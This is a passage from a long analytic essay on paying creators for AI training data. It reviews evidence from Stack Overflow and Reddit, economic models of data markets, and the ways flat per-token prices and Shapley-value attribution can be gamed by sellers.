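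Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites attributes to ChatGPT the effects of anything else that happened only at Stack Overflow. They instead compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 Reddit hobby communities. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. Detection software found too few AI-written posts to hide a loss of human posts as large as even the smallest decline that earlier researchers had reported for Reddit.

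Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. It often produced "effects" as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community had been growing apart for years. This is a good reason to distrust small estimates, but it casts less doubt on the Stack Overflow result, since slow drift is unlikely to remove a third of a site's posts in six months. Their study does show that AI has not reduced public writing everywhere. Reddit's users kept posting even though Reddit was licensing their posts to AI companies by early 2024. When they extended the comparison to 2024 and 2025, they had to account for Google's new AI answers, which drew on Reddit and may have sent it more visitors.

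Stack Overflow's decline has at least three possible explanations: programmers no longer needed to ask questions there, volunteers lost their audience, or contributors objected to models training on their work. Payment would affect each differently.

There is strong evidence that programmers had less need to ask questions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python programming. Basic questions fell from 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. The decline in basic questions was concentrated in subjects that Stack Overflow had already covered heavily, where a model trained on the site should do best. Because these figures are shares, they don't show that people now ask more advanced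 questions. The number of advanced questions also fell if the total fell by more than about 72 percent.

Some of the decline matters little, because a thousandth question about how to write a loop adds little to a training set or to what programmers can look up. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no sign that the lost posts were mainly poor ones: the votes posts received hardly changed, and experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found instead that the decline was concentrated among newer users. Both studies cover only the first months, when ChatGPT was much weaker than current models.

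The evidence that creators produce less because they lose their audience is less direct. Burtch and colleagues found that visits to Stack Overflow fell along with questions. Volunteers there earn votes and reputation only if people see their answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut their answers more than their questions, and suggest that answering had become less rewarding because fewer developers would notice. Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's developer communities, and suggest that social ties protected them.

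### Objections to training

Some contributors did object to AI training on their work. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) covers Stack Overflow's discussions of its AI plans from April 2023 to July 2025. The company's May 2024 announcement that it would give OpenAI access to its posts received 1,065 more votes against than for. Of the reactions that dealt with compensation, 99 percent were negative. "We are literally curating Google's data set for free", one contributor wrote of a similar deal with Google. Others deleted their old answers or replaced them with gibberish, and one adopted a username containing the words "no longer feeds AI". Stack Overflow suspended some of them in response, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*.

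The timing makes it unlikely that these deals caused most of the decline. Posts fell fastest in the six months after ChatGPT's release, a year before the OpenAI announcement. Moderators went on strike in the summer of 2023, also after that first fall, because the company had overturned a ban on AI-written answers. Scholtz and colleagues make no claim about cause, and they drew their main sample from the site's more established users, who had the most work at stake. Those users also do much of the editing and checking, so losing a few hundred of them could harm the site more than the number of posts would suggest.

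In other studies of artists, it is also hard to tell whether they produced less because they objected to AI or because they faced competition from it. Peukert and colleagues cite research by Lin, which found that contributors to the art website DeviantArt published 22 percent less after it introduced an AI image generator. Some may have been protesting, and others may have expected the generator to take their buyers. Unsplash provides better evidence of a reaction to training itself, because both groups of photographers faced the same image generators but only one had work in the commercial dataset.

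### Does money bring the work back?

People who produced less without payment would not necessarily produce more with it. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot has no need to post the question on Stack Overflow, however much OpenAI pays the site. A volunteer who misses having an audience might accept money instead, or might find a few cents an answer insulting. Someone who objects to helping an AI company may refuse any sum the company would realistically offer.

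A direct test would pay some contributors for the use of their work in training, leave others unpaid, and compare how much each group produced. No published study appears to have done this. Unsplash+ comes close, but it offers photographers both payment and a ban on AI training, so we can't tell from its popularity which of the two they wanted. Shutterstock, a stock photography company, has a fund that pays contributors whose pictures go into AI training data, but nobody seems to have measured whether it led to more or better pictures. Peukert and colleagues mention the fund as one possible remedy, say it is unclear whether such attempts will work, and call for research on how compensation affects the quantity and quality of training data.

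The answer therefore depends mostly on evidence from outside AI. The closest case involving news is Australia's 2021 bargaining code. Under the code, Google and Facebook faced compulsory arbitration unless they agreed to pay publishers, and they signed more than thirty agreements. The Australian Treasury reviewed the code's first year and concluded that some of the money had helped to employ more journalists. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation, for example, used its share to hire more than 50 people in regional areas.

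This shows that a publisher can use such money to fund reporting. It does not show how much reporting the code added overall, because the contracts were confidential, publishers did not have to spend the money on journalism, and there was no similar group of Australian publishers outside the scheme for comparison. Like today's AI licences, the payments were mostly fixed sums. When Facebook's owner, Meta, announced in 2024 that it would not renew its agreements, publishers that had relied on them to hire staff had to find other money for the salaries. A newsroom funded by an AI licence would face the same risk.

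Italian opera offers a cleaner test of whether pay increases output, because the timing of copyright depended on Napoleon's victories rather than on the state of opera. Lombardy and Venetia adopted copyright in 1801 under French rule, while other Italian states, including some that later came under French control, adopted it much later. *Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) used records of 2,598 operas that opened in eight Italian states between 1770 and 1900, and found that states with copyright produced more new operas and more that proved popular and lasting. Later extensions of copyright beyond the composer's death had no comparable benefit, as economists who criticized America's copyright extension would have predicted.

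Copyright increased what a composer could earn from one more opera, because he could collect money when other theatres staged it. This gave him a reason to write the next one and to make it good. Paying writers for each use of a new article might have a similar effect, but theatres chose operas that audiences wanted to hear again, whereas an AI company might pay for text because it is plentiful, recent or easy to process.

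Recorded music gives us reason not to assume that lost income always means less work. After the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, revenue from recordings fell sharply. Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, measured the quality of each year's music using critics' retrospective lists and data on how long people went on buying and playing it. He found no decline after Napster. Recording and distributing music had meanwhile become much cheaper, so musicians could release songs that would once have lost money. In the earlier notation, *r* fell but so did *c*. There might have been even more good music if revenue had held up, so Waldfogel's result does not show that revenue is irrelevant.

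AI makes some writing cheaper in the same way, so the number of articles could hold up or even grow without any payment for training. But cheaper recording equipment still recorded human musicians, while much of the cheaper text may come from models and add little that models don't already have. Costs will also fall more for some kinds of writing than for others. A model can turn a reporter's notes on a trial into an article in seconds, but she still has to spend the day in court to take them. Work like hers is more exposed to a loss of income than music was after Napster, and a payment for each new piece would have the best chance of increasing output there.

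## What do economic models predict if creators are paid?

No direct test of payment exists, so economists have tried to predict its effects with models. Each model is a small set of equations describing what each party wants and what it can choose. The economist then looks for an equilibrium, where no party could do better by changing only its own choices. Six recent models give different predictions about whether payment leads to more, better or more varied writing, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions about who buys, what buyers pay for, and whether creators can take their work back.

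### One buyer and overlapping writers

In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues first assume strong property rights, so an AI company has to buy every text it trains on. A single company offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and the creators then decide how hard to work. The company wants accurate AI at a low cost. Each creator wants to maximize her payment minus the cost of her effort, and that cost rises more steeply the harder she works.

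Each text in this model is an estimate of the right answer to some question, and it contains two kinds of error. The writer makes some mistakes of her own, which she can reduce with effort, and she shares others with many writers, such as those that come from a common prejudice or convention. Averaging many texts cancels out the individual mistakes but leaves the shared ones. Dai and colleagues measure the AI's quality by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its remaining error.

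Suppose two travel writers describe the same city, and both rely on the same outdated guidebook. Each writer's own mistakes have a variance of 1, and so do the mistakes they both take from the guidebook. With one text, the total variance is 2, so the precision (1 divided by the variance) is 0.5. Averaging the two texts halves the variance of the individual mistakes but not of the shared ones, so the total variance falls only to 1.5 and the precision rises by 0.17, to 0.67. If the second writer had explored the city without the guidebook, her text would have added 1.0. More texts based on the guidebook could never raise the precision above 1.

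The general formula is

*K* = Σ*h*ᵢ − (Σ*h*ᵢ*β*ᵢ)² / (1/*v* + Σ*h*ᵢ*β*ᵢ²),

where *K* is precision, *h*ᵢ is writer *i*'s effort, *β*ᵢ is how strongly the shared error affects her, and *v* is the variance of that error. The first term is what the texts would be worth if their errors were unrelated, and the second is what overlap takes away.

If the company pays each guidebook writer what her text adds to the other's, each receives 0.17. Together they get 0.33 for two texts worth 0.67. Each writer's sale weakens the other's position because it gives the company much of what the other offers. Meta valued books the same way when it argued that no single book was worth anything as training data.

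The company's market power lowers payment even for a writer whose work overlaps with nobody's. Suppose each unit of her effort adds 1 to precision, and effort *h* costs her *h*²/2. She works until one more unit would cost her as much as the company pays for it, so the company has to offer a price of *h* per unit to get effort *h*, and its bill is *h*². The company maximizes precision minus its bill, *h* − *h*², and chooses *h* = 0.5. The payment only moves money from the company to the writer, so the only cost to society is the cost of her effort. The best outcome for society therefore maximizes *h* − *h*²/2, which gives *h* = 1. The company's price is so low that she puts in only half that effort.

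Dai and colleagues attribute the failure of strong property rights to both overlap and market power, but in their mathematics market power contributes more. They show that a price equal to each creator's marginal contribution would lead to the best level of effort, however much the creators' work overlapped. Overlap mainly reduces creators' total earnings, which matters if they have fixed costs or could earn more elsewhere. The real market has several buyers, and competition between them should reduce their market power and therefore the shortfall in effort.

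### The originality penalty

Original writers' effort falls further short of the ideal than imitators' does, even though original texts add the most and the company offers a higher price for them. Dai and colleagues call this the originality penalty. A fully original writer puts in half the ideal effort, while each writer in a large crowd of similar imitators puts in about 79 percent.

The difference comes from how quickly extra effort loses its value. For the original writer, another unit always adds 1, so buying less doesn't make the next unit more valuable. For a large crowd of imitators, another unit adds roughly *A*/*h*², where *A* is a constant. At the ideal effort, this value equals the cost of another unit, so *A*/*h*² = *h*. The company's bill rises twice as fast as the creators' cost, so it stops where *A*/*h*² = 2*h*. Its *h*³ is therefore half the ideal value, and its *h* is about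 0.79 of the ideal. In effect, the company needs the first report of a piece of news almost as much as society does, and even the ideal outcome includes little effort on the fiftieth report.

The penalty is relative to an ideal market, not to a world without payment. Creators in this model have no readers and earn money only from the AI company, so without payment they make no effort. In the notation of the gardening example, *r* is zero. The result gives no reason to think a novelist who already sells books would become less original if an AI company started paying her.

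### The curse of precision

Dai and colleagues then model the market over time, with original writers and imitators. As the AI becomes more precise, imitators rely on it more, so the error they share grows. Old text gradually loses its value, and the company has to keep buying new text. It pays everyone the same price and considers only its immediate profit.

Under these conditions, a shortage of original work does not raise the price. Once the company has plenty of imitative text, more of it is worth almost nothing but costs as much as original text. The most the company can afford to pay is the value of original work multiplied by the original writers' share of all sellers. If there are nine imitators for every original writer, the price stays below a tenth of what original work is worth. Dai and colleagues assume that a higher price attracts imitators faster than original writers, so raising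 the price would lower this limit.

Original writers with better options may then leave. If they all do, even unlimited imitative text can't raise the AI's precision above a ceiling. With the guidebook numbers, the ceiling is 1 if writers ignore AI, but it drops to 0.5 if the variance of their shared error rises by 2 for every unit of the AI's precision. Under this "curse of precision", better AI makes human writing more alike, which limits how much better the AI can get. This differs from the better-known problem of model collapse, in which AI gets worse from training on its own output, because here the company keeps buying new work from people.

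The argument has two weak points. To calculate the ceiling, Dai and colleagues assume rather than prove that original writers will leave. The argument also depends on the company paying a single price, but a company that could recognize original work could pay more for it, as it does in the short-run version of the model. The curse is therefore a more serious concern for flat rates per article or per page than for individually negotiated licences. As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would bargain for all creators and subsidize original work.

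### How payment can cost a creator her customers

In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues model a platform such as Shutterstock, which sells creators' pictures and also offers an image generator trained on those pictures. The model has two creators, one better than the other. Buyers differ in taste and value a picture less the further its style is from what they want. The generator can match any taste exactly, and its quality depends on the work of both creators.

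The platform moves first. It sets one price for creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Each creator then decides whether to stay, which costs her something, or to leave and take her training data with her. Buyers choose last. Without payment for data, a creator who stays receives

*α* × (her sales revenue),

where *α* is the share of revenue that the platform passes on. With payment, a creator may refuse to supply data, but if both supply it each receives

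*α* × (her sales revenue + half of all AI revenue).

The table applies the model's formulas to one of the paper's examples, in which the better creator's work has a quality of 0.7, the weaker creator's work has a quality of 0.4, and *α* is 30 percent.

| | Without payment for data | With payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of an AI picture | 0.55 | 0.55 |
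| Buyers who choose the weaker creator | 4.9% | 0% |
| Buyers who choose the better creator | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Buyers who choose AI | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | 0 | 0.071 |
| Better creator's income after costs | 0.028 | 0.081 |
| Platform's profit | 0.429 | 0.389 |
| Buyers' gain beyond what they pay | 0.062 | 0.003 |

Without payment for data, the platform would like to move more buyers to AI, because it keeps all of the 0.55 from an AI picture but only 70 percent of the 0.35 from a creator's picture. It could do this by raising the price of creators' pictures, but it keeps that price down to retain the weaker creator. Her sales only just cover her costs at 0.35, so a higher price would drive her away, and the generator would lose her data.

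Once creators receive a share of AI revenue, the weaker creator's share is about fifteen times her costs. She will stay even if nobody buys her pictures, so the platform no longer has to protect her sales. It raises the price of creators' pictures to 0.63, which is more than hers are worth even to a buyer who shares her taste exactly. The better creator keeps only the customers who like her style enough to pay more than the AI price, and the weaker creator keeps none, even though the generator is no better or cheaper than before.

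Both creators end up with more money. Buyers' gain falls by about 95 percent, and in this example the platform also loses, so it would pay only if the law required it. If creators' costs were higher, keeping them through sales would be more expensive, and the platform might choose to pay for data. Total gains across all parties rise by about 5 percent because more buyers get a picture that suits them exactly.

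Better AI widens the gap between the systems with and without payment for data. Without payment, the platform charges more for AI pictures as they improve, but creators' prices and sales stay the same. With payment, the platform also keeps raising the price of creators' pictures, until the generator serves every buyer and both creators earn money only from data payments.

Luo and colleagues also divide the AI money by how much each creator's work adds to the generator's quality. If both creators' work is equally useful for training relative to its quality, this changes only their incomes. In the example, the weaker creator's share drops from a half to about 36 percent, which still covers her costs, and she still loses all her customers. If her work is much less useful for training than its quality suggests, her share may no longer cover her costs, and the equilibrium then breaks down. Luo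 and colleagues do not work out what replaces it, so the platform might protect her sales again or let her go. Equal shares keep her on the platform even when her work adds very little to the generator's quality.

She can also regain customers if the generator is hard to use. In the example, this happens once a buyer's effort to get the right picture exceeds about 0.36, roughly two thirds of what the picture is worth.

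The prediction depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to old work would have less reason to protect anyone's sales, even without payment. It also depends on one company setting both prices, as a stock photography site does. OpenAI doesn't set the subscription price of *The Wall Street Journal*, so paying News Corp can't lead OpenAI to raise it. Finally, the model treats creators' quality as fixed, so it shows who would remain on the platform but not whether data payments would lead them to make anything new.

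### When AI answers the easy questions

In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, Gans (2024) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about sites like Stack Overflow, where people write without pay. In the model, a user posts a question, and possible contributors see it one at a time. Each contributor benefits from any answer and gains extra satisfaction or reputation by writing it herself. But if she does nothing, someone else may answer later and save her the effort, so she answers only when the effort is below some limit.

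AI answers the easy questions before anyone posts them, and other people are less likely to answer the harder ones that remain. Since a contributor can no longer count on somebody else to answer, she becomes willing to take on harder questions herself.

Suppose the trouble of answering a question is spread evenly from 0 to 10. An answer is worth 10 to her, each round of waiting reduces that by a tenth, and the reputation she earns just makes up for the basic effort of writing. By Gans's equation, the most trouble she will accept is then 2.8. If AI answers everything up to 2, her limit rises to 3.8, so AI and people together answer everything up to 3.8.

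However, people now cover a range 1.8 wide, down from 2.8, so they write fewer but harder answers. This is still good for a developer whose AI already handles the easy material. The shift to harder answers also fits the growing share of advanced questions that Han and colleagues found at Stack Overflow.

If an AI company in this model adds 1 to the reward for each answer, every contributor becomes more willing to answer. That gives each of them more reason to wait for somebody else, which weakens the effect of the payment. In the example, the limit rises by only about 0.6 without AI and about 0.5 with it. Gans concludes that an AI company would not pay for some worthwhile answers.

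Gans's optimism depends on the private reward for answering not shrinking. He accepts that it could shrink if fewer people were around to award reputation points, or if contributors disliked giving free data to commercial AI companies. He also notes that a site might lose too much advertising revenue to stay open. Stack Overflow has had fewer visitors and angry contributors. Gans's reasoning applies less well to professionals such as freelance journalists, who don't hold back an article in the hope that a colleague will write it.

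### Choosing whether to share

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models creators who choose both how good their work is and whether the platform's AI may use it. The platform first announces what fraction of its AI revenue it will pay out, and it divides this money in proportion to the quality of the work each creator shares. Human work and AI output then compete for the audience's attention, which is also divided in proportion to quality.

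A creator in this model shares either all of her work with the AI or none of it. She shares if the payout fraction is larger than the fraction of the platform's total quality that her work would make up if she withheld it from the AI. Suppose everyone else shares, and the AI turns each unit of quality it receives into half a unit of its own. A creator who produces a tenth of all human quality will share if the platform pays out more than about 7 percent. One who produces half will share only if it pays out more than 40 percent, because she has the most audience to lose and her work would make the AI a much stronger rival.

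When one creator shares their work with the AI, it improves and takes some of every creator's audience. Withholding work then protects the others less, so they may share too. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. On a platform with many small creators, even a low payout can get everyone to share.

A higher payout also leads creators to produce better work, because each improvement earns them more AI money, as *p* did for the gardener. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove this effect for creators with identical costs and find the same pattern in simulations where costs differ. In the simulations, stronger AI reduced the total quality of human work, except when the platform paid out nearly all its AI revenue.

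Two assumptions favour this result. The first is that only human work attracts visitors to the platform, so the platform needs its creators even if its AI is excellent. The second is that "quality" is a single number that also includes quantity and how well the work follows current trends, so the model can't distinguish a creator who writes one excellent guide from one who writes five hasty ones.

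### Plentiful and scarce text

Payment may matter more when AI companies run short of human text. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) compares a law that lets an AI company train for free with one that makes it pay a fee for each piece of human work it uses. In the model, creators differ in skill, and each decides whether to write without AI, write with the company's AI tool, or write nothing. The company then decides how much human text to use to improve the tool.

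If there is plenty of unused human text, free training leads to better AI and a higher total income for creators, many of whom use the AI. Readers also gained in Yang and Zhang's numerical examples. A fee makes the AI company train on less text, which weakens its tool, and does almost nothing for people writing now because the company has little need for their work.

If the company can learn only from new human work, training on that work for free may end the supply. In one example, a successful piece earns 0.6, writing by hand costs 0.3, and writing with AI costs 0.15. The most skilled writer always succeeds by hand and makes a profit of 0.3. With an AI tool of quality 0.7, she succeeds 82 percent of the time and makes an average profit of 0.34, so she uses the tool, as does everyone else who writes. The company then gets no human text to train on. If it pays 0.4 for a good piece written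 by hand, her profit from writing one can rise to 0.7, so she has a reason to write by hand.

Yang and Zhang prove that in the extreme case where nobody would otherwise write by hand, paying creators leads to AI at least as good as free training does. In less extreme cases, a fee encourages human writing but also makes it more expensive to use, and either effect can be larger. Payment is more likely to help if the law gives AI-written work strong copyright protection, because such protection draws more people away from writing by hand.

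The model treats all text as equally plentiful or scarce, but scarcity varies by subject. The model therefore makes a stronger case for paying for live news, as buyers have begun to do, than for archives. Its case for payment also assumes that only human text can improve AI and that a cheap, accurate test can distinguish human text from AI text. The first assumption is too strong for current practice, since the Olmo 3 team used AI-written examples in post-training.

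### Text that is useful elsewhere

Payment could also lead people to write more on a subject than anyone wants to read. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2026) models a platform that tries to meet demand for material in several fields as cheaply as possible. It can buy the material from people or generate it with AI, and human work in one field can help the AI produce work in another. Only creators know their own costs, so the platform sets purchase and payment rules that give them no reason to lie about them.

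In one simulation, creators in two fields have the same costs, which rise very steeply with output. Work in the first field helps the AI produce material for the second, but not the other way round. If audiences want 5 units in the first field and 20 in the second, then under the model's equations the platform would buy about 9.3 units in the first, nearly twice what that audience wants. The extra work lets the platform buy less in the second field, where each further unit is very expensive, and reduces its total costs by about a tenth.

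Ai and colleagues call this overproduction, though it isn't wasteful for the platform. The extra text is writing for machines, since its main purpose is to help the AI write about something else. No field disappears, because the first few units of human work in any field cost little to produce and are very useful to the AI. The model doesn't show which kinds of text transfer well. If clear explanations of general principles do, payment might lead people to write many more of them than local court reports.

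Ai and colleagues also find that a data broker makes things worse when it signs a contract with the platform before learning creators' costs. The intermediary that Dai and colleagues propose avoids this problem only because they assume it is fully informed.

### Why the predictions differ

| Model | Quantity | Quality | Variety | Readers or buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | More effort than with no payment, but less than ideal | Below the ideal, with a ceiling if original writers leave | Original work falls furthest short, and writing may become more alike over time | Less accurate AI than they could have had |
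| Luo and colleagues | Both creators stay either way; new work is outside the model | No change in creators' work or AI | The weaker creator's work stops selling, but AI matches every taste | Worse off, because creators' work costs more |
| Gans | Somewhat more answers, with less effect once AI handles the easy questions | People answer harder questions | A wider range of difficulty, though popular subjects may crowd out others | Better off with AI, even if nobody is paid |
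| Keinan and Ben-Porat | Rises with the payout, as part of "quality" | Rises with the payout | Outside the model | More good human work to choose from |
| Yang and Zhang | More human work if text is scarce, almost no change if it is plentiful | AI may be better if text is scarce, but is worse if it is plentiful | Outside the model | May gain if text is scarce, probably lose if it is plentiful |
| Ai and colleagues | More than audiences want in fields whose text helps elsewhere | Counted as part of quantity | No field disappears, but effort shifts between fields | Get at least as much as they want in every field |

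Some of these conclusions are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Dai and colleagues compare payment by a powerful buyer with an ideal market, while Luo and colleagues compare it with no payment for data. So a creator could earn more than before, as Luo and colleagues predict, and still receive too little to do her best work, as Dai and colleagues predict.

The optimistic predictions about output come from models in which creators earn more by doing more or better work. This is true of Keinan and Ben-Porat's model, and of Yang and Zhang's when text is scarce. In Luo and colleagues' model, creators can't change their work, so payments affect only who stays. Publishers' fixed-sum licences resemble this last case, so Keinan and Ben-Porat's result isn't evidence that such licences will improve journalism.

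The models also differ in whether creators have reasons to write other than AI money. In Dai and colleagues' model, only payment keeps writers working. Gans's contributors care about their reputation and want to see questions answered, so they would carry on without it. Most real creators are somewhere in between. Payment probably matters most to people who are losing readers to AI answers and have no other reason to write, such as a freelancer who lives on fees for product reviews.

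All six models assume that the buyer can measure what it pays for. Dai and colleagues treat effort as verifiable under a contract, and Gans assumes the AI company can check perfectly whether an answer is right. Ai and colleagues allow creators to lie about their costs, but not about the quality of their work. A writer cannot earn more in any of the models by padding her text, copying it, or selling it under several names.

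## How can a payment formula be gamed?

The simplest way to pay for training text is a flat price per token. Suppose AI companies set aside $1 billion for 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's training set. Every million tokens then earns about $67, and a 1,000-word article, at roughly 1,333 tokens, earns 9 cents.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) reports that a recruiter for Mercor, a company that hires people to produce training data, advertised copywriting at $45 an hour and up. At $45 an hour, 9 cents pays for about seven seconds of work. In the notation of the gardening example, *p* is so small that almost nobody would write an article because of it. The fund would have to grow to about $2 trillion to cover even four hours of a copywriter's time.

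Nine cents is a good price for someone who generates the article with a language model. A seller of filler doesn't need a newer model than GPT-4o mini, a small model for which OpenAI charged 60 cents per million tokens of output when it was introduced in 2024. At that price, the article costs less than a tenth of a cent to generate, so the fund would pay about 110 times the cost.

Sellers would therefore submit large amounts of machine-generated text, as people have on platforms that pay by volume. If the fund stayed at $1 billion, each new article would lower the rate for all the others, and sellers would keep adding text until the rate fell to the cost of generating it. By then the fund would be paying for about 1,670 trillion tokens. The original 15 trillion would make up 0.9 percent of them and earn $9 million. If the company instead guaranteed $67 per million tokens, its bill would have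 no upper limit.

Filters help less than one might expect. The Olmo 3 team kept about one in eighty of the web documents it started with. If a company paid only for documents that passed such a filter, and machine-written articles passed at the same rate, a seller would have to generate about eighty articles for each one that earned money. Generating them would cost 6.4 cents, which is less than the 9-cent payment. Sellers would also learn what the filter favours. A company could shut them out by paying only for text from before some past date, but then nobody would be paid for new writing.

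### The Shapley value

A company could instead pay for what each work contributes. Suppose Ana and Ben have each written a guide to roses with the same information, and Chloe has written the only guide to a rare orchid. Either rose guide makes a model worth $600 more, but using both adds nothing further. The orchid guide adds $400 regardless of which other guides are used.

If the company pays each writer her marginal contribution to the full collection, Chloe gets $400 and the other two get nothing, because the model can do without either rose guide as long as it has the other. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what each work adds over every possible order of arrival. Ana's guide adds $600 in the half of the orders where it arrives before Ben's and nothing in the other half, so she gets $300. Ben also gets $300, Chloe gets $400, and the payments add up to the full $1,000.

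For *n* contributors, the formula is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every group *S* that excludes contributor *i*, and |*S*| is the number of members in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of arrival orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds by joining *S*.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, use this rule to divide the money from a single piece of AI output. They measure a group's value by how much more likely a model becomes to produce that output when it trains on the group's works as well as on public domain text:

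*v*(*S*) = log [ probability with the works of *S* / probability with public domain text alone ].

Each owner's Shapley Royalty Share is her Shapley value divided by the total for all owners, with negative values set to zero. Suppose Ana's work makes a sentence 4 times as likely, Ben's makes it twice as likely, and the two together make it 16 times as likely. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers are 2, 1 and 4. Ana adds 2 if she comes first and 3 if she comes second, so her Shapley value is the average, 2.5. Ben's is 1.5. Out of each dollar set aside for royalties, Ana gets 62.5 cents and Ben gets 37.5.

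Wang and colleagues tried this on paintings, logos and text. For text, they trained a small language model on web pages and then on various combinations of five collections. When they tested it on a medical abstract, the two medical collections had the highest values and Wikipedia had a small one. The proceedings of the European Parliament, many of them in foreign languages, had a negative value.

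The shares were nearly equal when a picture had little to do with any of the owners' works. Wang and colleagues regard this as fair, but the formula divides the whole royalty however little the owners contributed. Unless the developer pays out less for such pictures, four painters' estates would each collect about a quarter of the royalty on an image that barely draws on their work.

### The cost and accuracy of attribution

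Calculating each contributor's share exactly requires training a separate model for every combination of contributors, and each new contributor doubles the number of combinations. Ten publishers make 1,024 combinations, which would cost $2.8 billion at the Olmo 3 team's estimate of $2.75 million per training run. Twenty publishers would cost about $2.9 trillion. Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of large owners. They warn that a very small source's share would be tiny and mostly noise, which rules out paying individual writers this way.

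Researchers have found several shortcuts, such as sampling some of the orders instead of using them all. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to predict the Shapley values, which avoids restarting the calculation for each new output. Preparing the second model still requires many training runs on parts of the data. The researchers tested the method on image collections.

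Other methods avoid retraining. *Computational Copyright* (2023), which proposes royalties for AI music, points out that a streaming service knows which song it played. A language model combines what it learned from many texts, so most of these methods look at the direction in which each document shifts the model's internal numbers during training. They credit a document if it shifts those numbers toward the answer the model later gave.

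In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value. They trained an existing model further on documents stating these facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each one from. Then they asked it a question and had each method rank the documents by influence.

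When one document stated each fact, TRAK, the most accurate method, found that document about 90 percent of the time. When fifty documents stated each fact in different words, TRAK found fewer than 10 percent of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent, and the others in this family stayed below 35 percent. This is a serious weakness in a payment formula, because useful facts usually appear in many places.

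Yu and colleagues also added documents that copied the format of the test question but were about something else. TRAK's success rate dropped to nearly zero, so documents without the answer took almost all of the top places. If payments were based on such a ranking, a seller could earn money by phrasing pages like the questions people ask chatbots, even if the pages didn't answer them. An old search method that matches words did well throughout because each invented fact contained a distinctive name, but a seller could fool that method even more easily by repeating the right words.

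Much of the trouble came from the usual calculation, which multiplies each token's influence by 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model has learned the decisive word so well that *q* is 0.99, the word keeps only a hundredth of its influence. The methods then average over the whole document, so hundreds of irrelevant words dilute what remains. Yu and colleagues removed the multiplier and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, this raised the simplest method's success rate from 1 percent to 100 percent, and across methods and datasets the gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

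Attribution is improving quickly, and a buyer in a few years may have much better tools. But these tests used at most thousands of documents, not billions, and nobody tried to fool the corrected methods. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), attackers raised their pay to between 185 and 643 percent of the honest amount by making changes to their data too small for a person to notice.

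Buyers can influence the result too, because a contribution is measured as improvement on a test that the buyer normally chooses. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) kept the training data fixed and added random noise to the test examples. The Shapley values shrank toward zero, and fewer stayed positive. A company that paid a set amount per unit of value could therefore cut its bill by using a noisier test, and sellers would have trouble telling whether the noise was deliberate. Shen and colleagues propose a correction, but it requires a clean version of the test for comparison.

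### One seller under several names

A supplier can cheat even when the Shapley value is calculated perfectly. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two suppliers, A and B, whose data are worthless separately and worth 1 together. Each has a Shapley value of one half. A then divides its data between two shell companies so that the data are worth something only when both companies and B take part. There now appear to be three equally necessary suppliers, so each gets one third, and A collects two thirds for the same data.

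More generally, if *n* suppliers are all necessary and one of them splits into *k* names, its income grows by a factor of

*nk* / (*n* + *k* − 1).

With ten suppliers, one that splits into ten names goes from 10 percent of the money to 10/19, or about 53 percent.

The formula divides value among perfect substitutes in the same way when one seller has made copies. If Ana posts her rose guide again under another name, there are three identical guides, each worth $200 by the Shapley formula. Ana's income rises from $300 to $400 and Ben's drops from $300 to $200, while Chloe still gets $400 for her orchids.

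Using false names is profitable only if each one costs less than it brings in, and creating an account on most websites is free. In the earlier example of A and B dividing $1 million, A's second name brings in an extra $167,000, the third $83,000, and the tenth about $9,000. If each additional name cost $10,000 in paperwork and identity checks, A would stop at nine names.

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can fix this while giving every name its exact Shapley value. Their example is the proof, because such a rule must pay A one half under one name and two thirds under two, so A gains by splitting. The theorem does not rule out other formulas, such as the Banzhaf value, which averages a contributor's additions over all groups rather than all orders. In the example, A would earn nothing extra from a second name and would lose money with a third. But Banzhaf values don't generally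 add up to the total. If A used three names, they would add up to only half of it, and scaling them up to the full total would give A three quarters.

### Paying for clusters of similar works

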